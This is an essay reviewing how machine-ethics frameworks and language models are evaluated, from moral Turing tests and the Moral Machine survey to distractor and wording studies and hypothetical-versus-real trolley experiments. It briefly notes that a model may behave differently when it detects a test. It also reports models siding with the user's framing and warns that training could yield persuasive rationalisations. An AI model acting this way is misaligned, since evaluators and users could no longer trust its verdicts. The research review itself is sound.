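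A machine could fail this test because its answers were noticeably better than the human's. Allen and his co-authors therefore also described a comparative version, in which the judge decides whose answers are more moral and the machine passes if it does at least as well as the human. This fixes the problem, but the judge now has to apply a moral standard after all.

*Taking Turing by Surprise?* (2018) raises two more objections to testing whether a machine's moral reasoning is indistinguishable from ours. We may want machines to meet higher standards than we do, and moral agency can't be entirely a matter of the reasons one gives. Evaluators could, however, change the test to compare actions as well.

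Arnold and Scheutz (2016) reject the whole approach in *Against the moral Turing test* because they think imitation is the wrong basis for evaluation. A machine might pass by deceiving the judge, by reasoning badly in a convincingly human way, or while behaving less well than it could. They instead recommend verification, in which designers represent the machine's norms explicitly and make its reasoning transparent, so that people can check in advance how it will decide.

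For a framework made of explicit rules, this is a clear improvement, because evaluators can inspect the reasoning directly instead of inferring it from a conversation. But verification requires norms to verify against, and under Arnold and Scheutz's proposal, someone still has to choose them. The proposal is also hard to apply to language models, which don't contain a readable list of norms.

Language models have made the comparative test easy to run. Scientific American describes an experiment in which Danica Dillion, Kurt Gray and colleagues compared advice from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, with advice from Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". The 900 people they recruited online rated the model's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. According to The Decoder, the experiment covered 50 dilemmas, the ratings for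 nuance did not differ significantly, and the researchers concluded that AI can pass the comparative test.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, told Scientific American that people should be skeptical of such findings because the column's questions are so difficult. The result shows which advice online readers prefer, but people who need an ethicist's help with hard moral questions probably can't mark the answers reliably. *Contesting Artificial Moral Agents* (2026) still suggests that a machine that passes the moral Turing test may be a genuine moral agent, which seems far too strong.

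### Agreement with the public

The Moral Machine experiment is the largest attempt to find out what the public thinks a machine should do. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) describes its design. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed the site, which has been open to anyone since 2016. In each round, visitors face 13 randomly selected dilemmas in which a self-driving car can't avoid a fatal accident, and they choose which of two individuals or groups it should kill. The dataset contains almost 40 million decisions by 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

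The researchers estimated nine preferences. Each is the probability of sparing characters with some attribute minus the probability of sparing characters with the opposite attribute, averaged over everything else in the scenarios. The value for people over pets was 0.58, so if one side always survives, visitors spared the people about 79% of the time and the pets about 21%.

| Preference | Strength |
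|---|---|
| People over pets | 0.58 |
| More lives over fewer | 0.51 |
| Younger over older | 0.49 |
| Lawful pedestrians over jaywalkers | 0.35 |
| Higher over lower social status | 0.35 |
| Fit over unfit | 0.16 |
| Women over men | 0.12 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 |
| Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 |

If agreement with these data were the standard, a car would score higher for sparing people of higher social status than for ignoring status. Anyone who finds this unacceptable is using some other standard to correct the survey.

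Which public the developers have in mind also matters. The researchers found three clusters of countries: Western, Eastern, and Southern, the last made up of Latin America and countries with French influence. People in the Eastern cluster gave much less weight to sparing the young. A car tuned to the preferences of one cluster would score worse against those of another, even if it behaved the same way.

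Even within one country, the result depends on which options the researchers offer. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray suspected that many people would prefer to treat the potential victims equally, which the Moral Machine didn't allow. With only two options, 96.1% of their respondents wanted cars to save children over elderly people. When Bigman and Gray added an option to treat both equally, 22.2% chose the children and 77.3% chose equality.

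Paulo and colleagues object that the equality option in that study was the only one that didn't mention killing, so some respondents may have thought that nobody would die. Bigman and Gray corrected the wording in a second study of 843 people in the United States, and 61.1% still chose equality over saving the young. Saving more lives had much more support than saving the young, with 81.6% in favour.

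Awad and colleagues replied with unpublished data from their site. They had let 585,531 visitors correct their inferred preferences with sliders, and a visitor could express equality by moving a slider to the middle. Nearly all adjusted at least one slider, but the strong preferences, including the one for the young, stayed strong. Paulo and colleagues suggest that people may have been reluctant to contradict the choices they had just made. They also note that "equality" could mean either ignoring personal characteristics or choosing at random, which would often kill the larger group.

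A framework that ignores age would therefore disagree with 96% of respondents to one of Bigman and Gray's questionnaires and agree with 61% of those to another. Developers who want to measure social acceptance have good reason to ask the public, and Awad and colleagues argue that ethicists' recommendations on such decisions would be useless if they strayed too far from what ordinary people think. But a framework that passes such a test has matched the answers to one particular questionnaire, and evaluators should at least check whether it still passes when the questionnaire offers different options.

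### Law and professional codes

Laws have an authority that neither surveys nor individual ethicists have, and they are already written down. Ronald Arkin designed an architecture for military robots around the laws of war, including an "ethical governor" that stops the robot from considering forbidden acts. Nallur found no experiments that tested how well such robots coped with difficult situations. Later, Arkin and a colleague worked on a robot for people with Parkinson's disease and their carers, using rules from the medical literature. For example, the robot intervened if the patient started yelling.

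Passing a legal test shows that the machine obeyed the rules in the cases tested. Some rules, such as the ban on attacking cultural heritage sites, are easy to check, but others call for judgement. The laws of war require harm to be proportionate to the military objective, and according to Nallur, no known ethical governor could work out whether a response is proportionate. An evaluator would need a lawyer or a court to decide.

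Laws also tend to be least helpful in the cases that developers like to simulate. Germany drafted the first comprehensive law on self-driving cars, but Paulo and colleagues call its treatment of moral dilemmas ambiguous. And much bad conduct is legal. For example, a care robot that uses guilt to make a patient exercise may not break any law. Other standards govern the developers' work more than the machine's decisions. The engineering standard IEEE 7000 addresses ethical concerns during design, so complying with it is evidence of how a team worked.

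### Consistency across cases

Consistency is one standard that evaluators can apply despite this disagreement, because it needs no outside answers. They can change something morally irrelevant, such as the order of the options, and see whether the machine's verdict stays the same. If the verdict reverses and the case has a right answer, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong. Passing the test is much less informative than failing it, because a machine can be consistently wrong. A care robot that accepts every refusal, even from a delirious patient, would pass.

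De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, found this gap in a trained language model. They wanted to improve a small model's moral judgement by rewarding it for good arguments. They took 185 conflicts between two duties from four classic novels and kept the 156 in which a logic solver confirmed that either duty could be fulfilled, but not both. The model argued each dilemma from the standpoint of five moral theories in turn, which made 780 training prompts.

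For each prompt, the model wrote eight answers and judged them itself. It compared all 28 pairs twice, once in each order, and a preference that changed with the order counted as a tie. Training rewarded answers that won these comparisons. The researchers then tested the model on three outside benchmarks.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places (lower is better) | 14.3% | 6.6% |
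| Model sides with whoever is telling the story (lower is better) | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Model accepts the user's framing (lower is better) | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Model picks the correct moral of a fable (higher is better) | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more than twice as consistent on ambiguous scenarios. It also gave more direct advice, with indirect replies falling from 25.5% to 6.2%. But it still sided with the narrator in nearly half of the everyday conflicts, whichever party was narrating, and it did slightly worse on the fables. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts learns to use the easiest premise available, which is the one the user supplied.

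The pattern appeared again when the researchers replaced the novels with synthetic dilemmas, and when they trained the model's private reasoning as well as its answers. Both variants were about as consistent as the main model and more inclined to side with the narrator. The researchers also gave the untrained model four well-chosen examples in its prompt. Changes of verdict fell to 2.1%, and the model sided with the narrator less often, in 26.8% of cases. But it accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of posts, and it declared 32 of 587 clear-cut scenarios irresolvable, up from 5.

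The evidence is limited. The researchers trained one small model, once in each configuration, and the drop on the fables was only 3.1 percentage points. Their measures of validity also depend on standards that somebody chose. The fable benchmark accepts only one moral for each story, and the advice benchmark counts accepting the user's framing as a failure, although users sometimes describe their situation correctly. Still, the results show that training can make a model more consistent without clearly improving its judgement, so passing a consistency check rules out only one kind of defect in a framework.

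### The quality of reasons

Dennis and colleagues want benchmarks to take account of reasons as well as verdicts. Many philosophers regard giving reasons as a fundamental part of ethical reasoning. Reasons also let people disagree with a decision and still recognise it as competent. One machine might advise Hal to take the insulin because his life is at stake, and another might advise against it because the insulin is Carla's. An evaluator could pass both, and fail a third machine that advised Hal to take it because Carla's house was nearby. Not every framework can easily give such reasons, and one that applies the laws of war may only be able to cite the rule itself.

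Someone also has to mark the reasons for a decision, and experts agree only moderately about what makes an argument good. Three experts rated the arguments in one collection that De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues used, and the correlations between the experts' ratings ranged from 0.43 to 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement. A larger model's correlation with each expert fell within that range, so by this measure it judged arguments about as well as another expert would.

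The small model also judged reasonably well. When it preferred the same argument in both orders of presentation, its choice matched the human favourite 78.5% of the time. The training changed how the model wrote much more than how well it judged. Afterwards, the model used "must" and "should" more often and "because" and "though" less often, and it wrote this way whichever moral theory it was defending. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues warn that the same method could produce persuasive rationalisations for a verdict chosen in advance.

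Evaluators would therefore do better to mark reasons on whether they identify the features that matter than on how well they read. They can also check whether a reason affected the choice by changing the feature it mentions and running the case again. If the machine makes the same choice but gives a different reason, the first reason probably didn't explain the choice.

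## How do scripted dilemmas differ from the conditions of deployment?

Whichever standard evaluators choose, they apply it to what a framework did in the cases they gave it. In the scripted medicine case, the author told the care robot that a patient had refused a heart drug, supplied the scores for harm and autonomy, and limited the robot to two actions. In a real flat, the patient might say she'll take the pill later, with yesterday's pill still untaken. The robot would then have to work out whether she is refusing the drug, how to score harm and autonomy, and what actions it could take.

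Nobody has told the robot that this is a refusal or how serious it is. The flat differs from the script in several ways, most of which give the robot a new way to fail. Researchers have studied some of these differences in language models, mostly by making scripted cases slightly less tidy.

### Noticing that there is a question

In a scripted dilemma, the author has already identified the moral question. The robot's formula runs because the author has entered a refusal. Once deployed in the flat, the robot first has to recognise that a pill left on a table since yesterday may be a refusal. If it records the pill as delivered, the formula never runs, so how well the weights balance harm against autonomy makes no difference.

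Moral sensitivity is the ability to notice that a situation raises a moral question and which of its features matter. Authors do much of this work when they write a case. Kilov and colleagues describe five ways in which they do it:

- They include only details whose moral importance is unmistakable.
- They use words like "steal" or "save" that already carry a judgement.
- They frame the story as a dilemma, usually ending in a forced choice.
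- They leave out details that might attract attention without mattering.
- They rely on the reader's assumption that anything mentioned is relevant.

A scripted dilemma might read, "A competent patient refuses a heart drug. Should the robot call the doctor?" This wording states as fact things that may be uncertain in deployment. A doctor might have to assess in person whether the patient is competent, and what the script calls a refusal might have been only a vague remark.

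### Finding the features that matter

Suppose the robot does realise the patient is refusing, and that this time the pill is only a painkiller. She has also complained about the neighbours, asked what day it is twice and turned up the television. The repeated question may mean she is confused and that her refusal isn't really an autonomous choice. If the robot misses this sign, it accepts her refusal, as it did in the scripted painkiller case. If it notices and lowers the autonomy score to 0, the result is +2 and it calls the doctor.

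Kilov and colleagues ran two experiments to test how much ready-made cases help language models with this step. The first used 12 cases from published collections, including the well-known story of Heinz, whose wife is dying and who can't afford the drug that would save her. Six models and 22 members of the public listed up to five morally relevant features of each case they saw, weighted them, gave reasons, recommended an action and named any further information that would help. The researchers kept the best human answer to each case. Then 590 other people compared pairs of answers without being told which came from a model.

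Four of the six models beat the human answers at identifying relevant features. GPT-4o had the largest lead, with a coefficient of 0.33 on a log-odds scale, which means people would prefer its answer to the human one about 58% of the time.

For the second experiment, the researchers adapted 12 unpublished stories, removing morally loaded language and surrounding the relevant facts with irrelevant ones. In one story, a man called Ethan visits a home to see whether it is suitable for a rescue cat. The text mentions the weather, a passing train and Ethan's height. Without using the word "neglect", it also describes three thin children in worn clothes who try to hug him, and a boss who tells him to keep quiet about what he saw.

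This time, no model beat the humans at identifying features, and three did significantly worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, with a coefficient of −0.35, which means people would prefer its answer only about 41% of the time. The models were still about as good as the humans at giving reasons and reaching a conclusion, which suggests that they struggled mainly with finding and weighting the features.

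The reversal rests on only 12 cases in each experiment, and the cases in the second were new as well as noisy. The human answers and the people judging them also changed between experiments. Professional philosophers, whom the researchers added to the second experiment, did no better than the public, either because they are no better at this or because the judges couldn't tell the difference. In both experiments, the researchers told the models to look for morally relevant features, so neither measured whether a model would notice a moral question on its own.

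In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about newer models. They used a language model to write 1,000 cases and gave them to eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each model listed the relevant features of a clean case and of the same case with noise added. The noise was a short pleasant, neutral or unpleasant story, irrelevant details, or an unrelated chat.

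A program compared the meaning of the features in the clean and noisy lists and scored each pair of lists for similarity, up to a maximum of 1. Nobody marked the lists as right or wrong. Lists for unrelated cases averaged between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model, while lists for clean and noisy versions of the same case averaged between 0.80 and 0.86. Noise often changed how many features a model listed, but mostly not what they were about. A much smaller and older model scored close to the level of unrelated cases under several kinds of noise, so the measure can detect at least large failures.

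The average similarity score may still miss small changes. Suppose a model lists six features of the painkiller case. With noise added, it repeats five of them, each scoring 0.86, but omits that the patient seems confused, and the closest match for that feature scores 0.61. The average is 0.82, well within the range the researchers observed, even though the model has left out the one fact that should change the decision. Kilov and colleagues also point out that a model giving the same generic list every time would get a perfect score. The newer models are probably better at ignoring noise, but we can't tell how much better from the two studies, because the earlier one compared models with people and the later one compared each model with itself.

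### Irrelevant moods and different words

A model can list the right features and still choose differently because of something irrelevant. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) looked at choices and verdicts instead of lists in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* They collected 30 short stories and 30 pictures that were mildly pleasant, neutral or unpleasant, such as a story about a bad smell. They then put these before moral questions from three existing benchmarks.

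The largest effect was on Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model. In cases with a clearly better option, such as whether to help or ignore a hit-and-run victim, an unpleasant story reduced the probability that the model chose that option by more than 30% on average. Much of this drop may come from adding any story at all, because neutral and pleasant stories also lowered the probability. Pictures had much weaker effects.

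GPT-4.1 was affected much less than the other three text models, which were all small open models, and many of its shifts weren't statistically significant. Telling models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help. Letting them reason first reduced the effect but didn't remove it, and one model's written reasoning included the possibility that an untidy roommate had put the user in a bad mood.

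If the care robot used a small model like these, a patient who complained about her drains before refusing her heart drug might be less likely to get a doctor. The scripted case wouldn't reveal this because it doesn't mention drains.

Wording also matters, as Libert and colleagues found, and in deployment the robot might hear about a refusal from the patient, her daughter or a nurse. van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested the effect of wording with 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models judged whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault. The researchers then had another model rewrite the posts without changing the conflict, and separately varied how they asked for the verdict.

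| What changed | Share of verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the same question repeated) | 8.3% |
| A trivial detail or sentence | 7.5% |
| A short remark meant to shift the blame | 10.8% |
| The point of view | 24.3% |
| Explanation requested before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Instructions moved to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| No instructions, only the story | 55.0% |

Trivial edits to the posts changed no more verdicts than chance did, but changing the point of view had a much larger effect. A remark meant to shift the blame might reasonably change a verdict if it adds evidence, but sometimes it had the opposite of its intended effect. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea because caffeine makes her anxious. When the rewritten post ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of a question, three of the four models switched from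 blaming no one to blaming him.

The last three rows aren't strictly comparable with the rows above, because they come from a smaller sample with equal numbers of each verdict, which contains more of the ambiguous cases where models' verdicts change easily. Still, moving the same instructions to a different place shouldn't change any verdicts, and it changed more than a fifth of them. Models designed to reason at length before answering also changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the format changed.

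### Uncertain facts and missing options

The script gives the robot exact numbers. In the flat, the robot has to estimate them, and it may be uncertain whether the patient has already taken a pill today. Suppose it assigns a 50% chance that she has, in which case calling the doctor would prevent 1 unit of harm, and a 50% chance that she hasn't, in which case calling would prevent 4. The expected harm prevented is 2.5, so the score is 2 × 2.5 − 3 = +2 and the robot calls the doctor. In half of these cases she will have already taken a pill, and the call will override her wishes for too little benefit. The robot could have avoided those calls by asking her whether she had taken one.

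A scripted case leaves nothing to find out, so asking questions has no value. A test that presents every fact as certain therefore can't distinguish a robot that checks when it is unsure from one that guesses. This is partly why Kilov and colleagues also asked what further information would be relevant. Four models beat the human answers to this question on the published cases, but only Gemini 1.5 Flash had a notable advantage on the noisy ones.

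The script also lists the options. In the flat, the robot has to generate options, such as coming back after dinner or ringing the patient's daughter, before it can rank them. If it doesn't generate the best one, it can't choose it, however well it ranks the others. A scripted choice between calling the doctor and accepting the refusal shows which of the two the robot ranks higher, but the robot might not have generated either without the list.

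van Nuenen and Sachdeva found something like this when they removed the list of verdicts and gave the models only the story. The share of answers that blamed the narrator alone fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and 21% of the answers gave no verdict at all. The models mostly offered sympathy and practical advice. Some of the 55% in the table is probably measurement error, since another model had to sort the free answers into verdicts, and two people sorting a sample of them agreed only 66.1% of the time. They agreed 88.7% of the time on the simpler question of whether the answer blamed the narrator. Still, a model that condemns someone when it has to choose a verdict may only offer comfort when it doesn't.

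### Choices with a past

The scripted patient refuses once, but a patient at home may refuse every evening. Suppose that missing one blood-pressure tablet does 1 unit of harm and missing five in a row does 5. A robot that treats each refusal as the first calculates 2 × 1 − 3 = −1 every evening, accepts the refusal and never calls the doctor. A robot that counts missed doses would calculate 2 × 5 − 3 = +7 by the fifth evening and call. A one-evening test can't distinguish between the two robots.

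Earlier events can also influence a model's decision when they shouldn't. In *Echoes of Deeds*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) asked eight small open models to act as a person facing a decision. In one example, Alex receives €30 in credit by mistake and has to decide whether to return all, half or none of it. Before each decision, the model read that the person had behaved well, neutrally or badly in an unrelated matter. The decision and the options stayed the same.

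The probability of the most moral option was between 0.1 and 15.4 percentage points higher after good past conduct than after bad, depending on the model. The effect was statistically significant in five of the eight models, and good conduct generally made more difference than bad. This isn't clearly a mistake, since a model playing Alex might reasonably infer that someone who has been honest before will be honest again. But a robot's log of its own conduct could influence it in the same way, and a test that starts with an empty log would not detect this.

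### People who don't follow the script

The scripted patient refuses her medicine and does nothing else, but a real patient can change her mind or try to mislead the robot. Once she learns that refusing the heart drug leads to a call to her doctor, she may accept the pill and hide it in a plant pot. The robot's records would then show fewer refusals, so it would appear to be doing better.

Simulated worlds with moving people are an improvement on written cases. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, built one for an agent that learns by trial and error. The agent must carry a package across a bridge on a grid. People walk about, and sometimes one falls into the water and will drown unless the agent pulls them out. The agent can also collide with someone and knock them off the bridge.

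A program called the moral judge corrects the agent's behaviour case by case. It teaches the agent not to push people into the water, to rescue anyone who has fallen in, and to put the rescue first if it can't do both. In initial experiments, the agent learned these duties and acted on them. Dargasz also hid how long a drowning person had left, to bring the test closer to real conditions.

Dargasz acknowledges that the simulation simplifies the real world in several ways. The people follow preset paths and a few simple rules, which makes them much more predictable than real humans. Dargasz thinks that giving them their own goals would still be unrealistic because they would then act too rationally. The simulation includes only two moral obligations and no other machines to coordinate with. Everyone who might need rescuing is a person without individual characteristics, though a real robot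 might have to choose between a person and an animal.

Part of the simulation program also gives the agent a list of the morally relevant facts that are true at each moment, such as that someone is in the water. A robot beside a real river would have to work this out from a camera image and tell a drowning person from a swimmer.

One of the agent's components depends on predictable conditions. It blocks any move that it predicts will push someone off the bridge, assuming that at most one move at a time could do so. The assumption fails if one person is in front of the agent on the bridge and another is behind it. Dargasz notes that this never happened in the versions used for the experiments. It could happen often on a busy bridge, so a perfect record in the simulation would be weak evidence of how the agent would behave in a crowd.

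### Hard cases are rare

Developers choose dilemmas that are hard, but most of the refusals a care robot encounters would probably be easy to handle. For example, a patient might want to take her pill in ten minutes because she has just made tea.

This changes what a good test score means. Suppose the robot calls the doctor in 95% of the cases that need a doctor and in 5% of those that don't. If half the test cases need one, 95% of its calls are justified. If only 10 of 1,000 refusals in real homes need one, a robot with the same error rates makes on average 9.5 justified calls and 49.5 unnecessary ones, so only 16% of its calls are justified. After a few weeks of mostly unnecessary calls, the doctor may stop answering.

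A test consisting entirely of moral problems can't detect whether a model also sees moral problems where there are none. Even the 1,000 cases that Kilov and colleagues used have this limitation, because the researchers selected cases with clear moral content.

Because hard cases are rare, a framework can also look worse in a test than it would in use. A robot that gets 70% of hard dilemmas and 99% of ordinary refusals right would score 70% on a test made only of dilemmas. If 1% of the cases it met in use were hard, it would be right 98.7% of the time. Whether this is reassuring depends on how much harm its mistakes do.

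### Why the differences compound

To do the right thing in the flat, the robot has to succeed at several steps in a row. In this constructed example, each rate applies only to the cases in which the robot succeeded at every earlier step.

| Step | Success rate | Share of all cases still on track |
|---|---|---|
| Notices the issue | 80% | 80% |
| Gets the facts right | 90% | 72% |
| Judges correctly | 95% | 68% |
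| Acts successfully | 90% | 62% |

The robot does the right thing in 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 62%, of cases. The score on a scripted test is 95%, because the author has done the noticing, supplied the facts and assumed that the action will work. The total loss is easy to underestimate because none of the four rates is very low.

A scripted test can also lead developers to work on the wrong problem. Perfecting the robot's judgement would raise its overall success rate only from 62% to 65%, whereas improving its noticing alone from 80% to 95% would raise the rate to 73%. The test can also rank two robots in the wrong order. Suppose a second robot judges correctly only 90% of the time but notices 95% of issues, and is otherwise the same. It would do the right thing in 69% of cases, compared with 62% for the first robot, but would score lower on the scripted test, with 90% against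 95%.

The gap grows when a situation involves several decisions. If the robot has to respond well to three refusals in a row, and the results are independent, its chance of getting all three right is about 23%. Based on 95% accuracy for each scripted judgement, that chance would be 86%.

The calculation overstates errors in one respect, because it counts every failed step as a wrong action. A robot that doesn't notice a patient refusing a painkiller will leave the patient alone, which is what it should have done anyway. But the calculation may overestimate the quality of judgement, because it uses the scripted rate of 95%, and the studies of distractors and wording suggest that a language model's judgement can change when the description does. It also ignores any effect real stakes might have on an agent's behaviour.

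### In defence of abstraction

Scripted cases are still useful because, like any experiment, they leave some things out in order to isolate others. If the care robot makes a wrong choice in a scripted case, its developers know that the fault lies in its scoring, because they supplied everything else. In the flat, the same wrong choice could come from the microphone, the patient's records or the scoring, and the developers might never find out which.

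Research on language models also relies on this advantage. La Cava and Tagarelli kept the decision fixed, so they could attribute a change in the models' choices to the past conduct. Kilov and colleagues gave up some of this advantage in 2025 by changing several things about their cases at once. A home trial would be even more realistic, but harder to interpret.

Abstraction becomes a fault when developers read the result as a forecast. They can fairly report that the robot, given the correct facts, chose the better of two listed options in 95% of cases. But saying that it handles refusals correctly 95% of the time is a prediction about homes, and the test doesn't measure how often the robot would notice a refusal, get the facts right or act on its choice.

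The defence also assumes that a part tested in isolation works the same way in the full system. This is true of the care robot's formula, which always produces the same score from the same inputs, regardless of who reports the refusal or how the flat smells. Developers can therefore test the formula separately and multiply its success rate by those of the other steps. A language model may have no such fixed rate of correct judgement. If its verdict depends on who tells the story and where the instructions appear, then 95% is its score for one wording and format, and developers would have to vary both before using that number even for the judgement step.

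## Do choices in hypothetical cases predict choices in real ones?

The care robot's formula gives the same score whether the patient is real or invented, but people may choose differently when their choice can hurt someone. This matters because many frameworks take their standard from people's answers about imaginary cases, as a car tuned to the Moral Machine survey would. A language model may also choose differently if it detects that a case is only a test.

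Hypothetical answers can predict how many people in a group will choose an option, which people will choose it, or both. Suppose 60 out of 100 nurses say they would call the doctor about a patient's refusal, and 60 later do. The answers predicted the total exactly, but as few as 20 nurses may be in both groups, in which case 80 of the 100 did the opposite of what they said. Answers can also underestimate the total but still show which nurses are most likely to call. This would happen if everyone were more willing to act when the case is real, but the nurses who were most willing on paper were still the most willing on the ward.

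### Five mice and one

Bostyn's team at Ghent University turned the trolley problem into a choice about mice (*Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, 2018). They reasoned that human victims would have to consent, which would distort a dilemma about people who never agreed to be in danger.

The students who faced the real choice first completed an online survey, rating how appropriate it would be to sacrifice someone for the greater good in ten hypothetical dilemmas. One or two weeks later, 192 of them came to the laboratory, one at a time. Each saw a shock machine wired to two cages, one holding five mice and the other a single mouse. An experimenter explained that in 20 seconds the five mice would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. When the timer ran out, no mouse received a shock. Another 83 students rated the same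 dilemmas, then read a description of the laboratory scene and said whether they would press the button.

Of the students who only imagined the scene, 34% did not press the button to save the five mice, compared with 16% of those who stood in front of the cages. The questionnaire would therefore have poorly predicted how many students pressed it, although a majority did in both versions.

The ten ratings also seemed to be a poor guide to what individual students actually did. Students who approved of sacrifice were more likely to say they would press the button, with an odds ratio of 2.14, where 1 would mean no relation. For the real button, the odds ratio was 1.35, which the team couldn't distinguish from no relation. Psychopathic traits and a taste for effortful thinking were both associated with approval of sacrifice in the ratings, but neither predicted the real choice.

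Students who had approved of sacrifice in the questionnaire did, however, doubt their real decision less and feel less uncomfortable about it. Among the students who pressed the button, those who had approved of sacrifice pressed it sooner. The questionnaire had evidently measured something about the students that was still present a week or two later, even if it didn't determine what they did.

### How strong is the mouse result?

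In one of several replies by psychologists in the same journal, Evans (2019) argues that the two groups need a direct comparison, because a significant result in one and a non-significant result in the other don't establish that the groups differ. A rough calculation from the published figures supports this. The 95% confidence interval for the real choice runs from about 0.7 to 2.7, which includes the 2.14 from the imagined one. If the two relations were equally strong, a gap between the results at least this large would occur about 36% of the time.

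Plunkett (2019) objects to how the team scored the questionnaire. For each dilemma, the students rated both sacrificing someone and refusing to, but the main analysis used only the ratings for sacrificing. Using the difference between the two ratings to predict the real choice gives an odds ratio of 1.56. This result falls just short of significance at the usual 0.05 level on a two-sided test (p = 0.077) but is significant on a one-sided test.

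The study also had limited statistical power, so it could have missed a real relation. The team planned for 200 participants, which by its own calculation would give a 75% to 95% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 1.68. The low end applies when nearly everyone makes the same choice, as happened here, so the study would have missed a relation of that size about one time in four. Both estimates are smaller than that. The study is decent evidence against a strong link between trolley answers and real choices, but it doesn't rule out a modest one.

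Two features of the design also weaken the comparison. The students in the hypothetical group answered the question about mice straight after the ten dilemmas, while those who faced the real choice had a week or more to change their minds, so time alone could explain some of the loss of prediction. Many students who faced the real choice also suspected that it was staged. On average, they said they had been 55% sure that no shock would come. Most still felt very uncomfortable, and leaving out the 12 who were completely certain didn't change the results.

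*Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* (Colman, Gold and Pulford, 2019) adds that researchers should measure judgement and action on the same dilemma. Otherwise, a person who would divert a trolley but not a shock may look inconsistent when she sees the two cases as different.

### Money against another person's pain

Sacrificial dilemmas set one person's welfare against that of several others, and the chooser gains nothing either way. *What we say and what we do* (FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues, 2012) studied the more ordinary conflict between another person's pain and the chooser's own profit.

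In the real version, 20 participants each received a £20 note. In each of 20 rounds, they could spend up to £1 to weaken an electric shock to another person, and spending the full £1 prevented it. They had met this person and had felt a mild sample shock themselves. After each decision, they watched a video of the other person's hand reacting. They believed the video was live, but it was a recording of an accomplice receiving real shocks. A random draw at the end could multiply whatever money they had left by up to ten. Another 26 people read a short description of the situation and said what they would do.

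On average, the readers said they would keep £1.53, while the people with real money kept £12.52. FeldmanHall and colleagues described the task to 88 other people, and 74% of them wrongly expected participants to be gentler when the shocks were real.

The difference is too large to dismiss, but the two groups faced slightly different questions. The readers made one decision about the whole £20, and only 7% said they would keep any of it. Everyone in the real version kept something, but keeping a little in a single round was enough to count. FeldmanHall and colleagues had also recruited the second group for a study of economic decisions, which may have encouraged its members to think about profit.

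A follow-up experiment used three more hypothetical versions, each closer to the real one. The first was a longer written description, and the second took people through all 20 rounds on a computer. In the last, 15 people met the other person, felt the sample shock and completed the rounds, but only imagined the money and the pain. Participants kept more money as the versions became more detailed, and those in the last version kept about as much as people deciding over real money.

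This result is hopeful for anyone who tests with simulations, because it suggests that much of the gap comes from thin descriptions, which developers can improve, rather than from the lack of real consequences, which they often can't fix. But it rests on comparing 15 people with 20, and only a large difference would have shown up in groups that small. A less hopeful explanation is that participants may have kept the imaginary money in the last version because nobody stood to suffer, so keeping it made no difference.

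### Pushing a virtual man

Virtual reality can also add detail without danger. Francis, Howard and colleagues (2016), in *Virtual Morality*, put 20 people on a virtual footbridge behind a large man, with a trolley heading for five others on the track. A voice told them that they could save the five by pushing him and it was their choice. They had ten seconds to decide and could push him with a joystick. Another 20 people read the footbridge case along with nine other dilemmas.

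Among the readers, 20% judged it acceptable to push the man and 10% said they would push him. In virtual reality, 70% of participants pushed him. Heart rates also rose more during the virtual dilemma than during the written one or a virtual task with no moral content.

Participants knew that nobody would die on this bridge either, so the result doesn't show that 70% of people would kill in a real emergency. The task just before may also have influenced their choices. To check whether virtual reality by itself would raise heart rates, the researchers first had participants in the virtual group push a virtual object when they heard a tone. Some may then have pushed the man because they thought the experiment called for pushing.

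| Choice | Imagined case | Real or virtual case |
|---|---|---|
| Let five mice receive the shock rather than one | 34% | 16% |
| Keep some of the money at another person's expense | 7% | 100% |
| Push the man off the footbridge | 10% | 70% |

Developers can't correct for the gap by adding a fixed amount to survey answers, because the kind of harm people were more willing to do varied between experiments. In the mouse and virtual footbridge experiments, people were more willing to harm one to save several than those who answered the hypothetical version. In the money experiment, they were more willing to harm someone for their own benefit. All three experiments used different people for the two versions. The money and footbridge studies therefore can't show whether the people who were most reluctant in the hypothetical version would have been the most reluctant in practice.

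### Shocks to human volunteers

Later experiments tested this with people in place of the mice. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* reports two studies with a total of 794 participants. Each participant could let two people receive a real electric shock, painful but safe, or redirect it to a third person. Bostyn writes in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality* that the participants had answered hypothetical dilemmas two weeks earlier. To redirect the shock, they had to approach the third person, make eye contact and push a button attached to that person's shoulder.

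This time the hypothetical answers predicted the real choices to some extent. The paper describes the prediction as moderate, and Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in his essay. This result conflicts with the mouse study less than it first appears to, because the mouse data didn't rule out a modest link. The earlier worry about volunteers also applies here, since the people in the chairs had agreed to take part.

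Participants then watched the shocks and faced the same choice again with the same people. About a third of them switched, mostly to spread the pain more evenly. Bostyn writes that the first decision gave no information about the second. This is compatible with two thirds of the participants repeating their choice. If 80% of people choose one particular option in each round, and their two choices are unrelated, 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% will switch.

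So even a real choice may not predict the next one well. A scripted dilemma run only once has no earlier round, so it would not capture whatever made these people change their minds.

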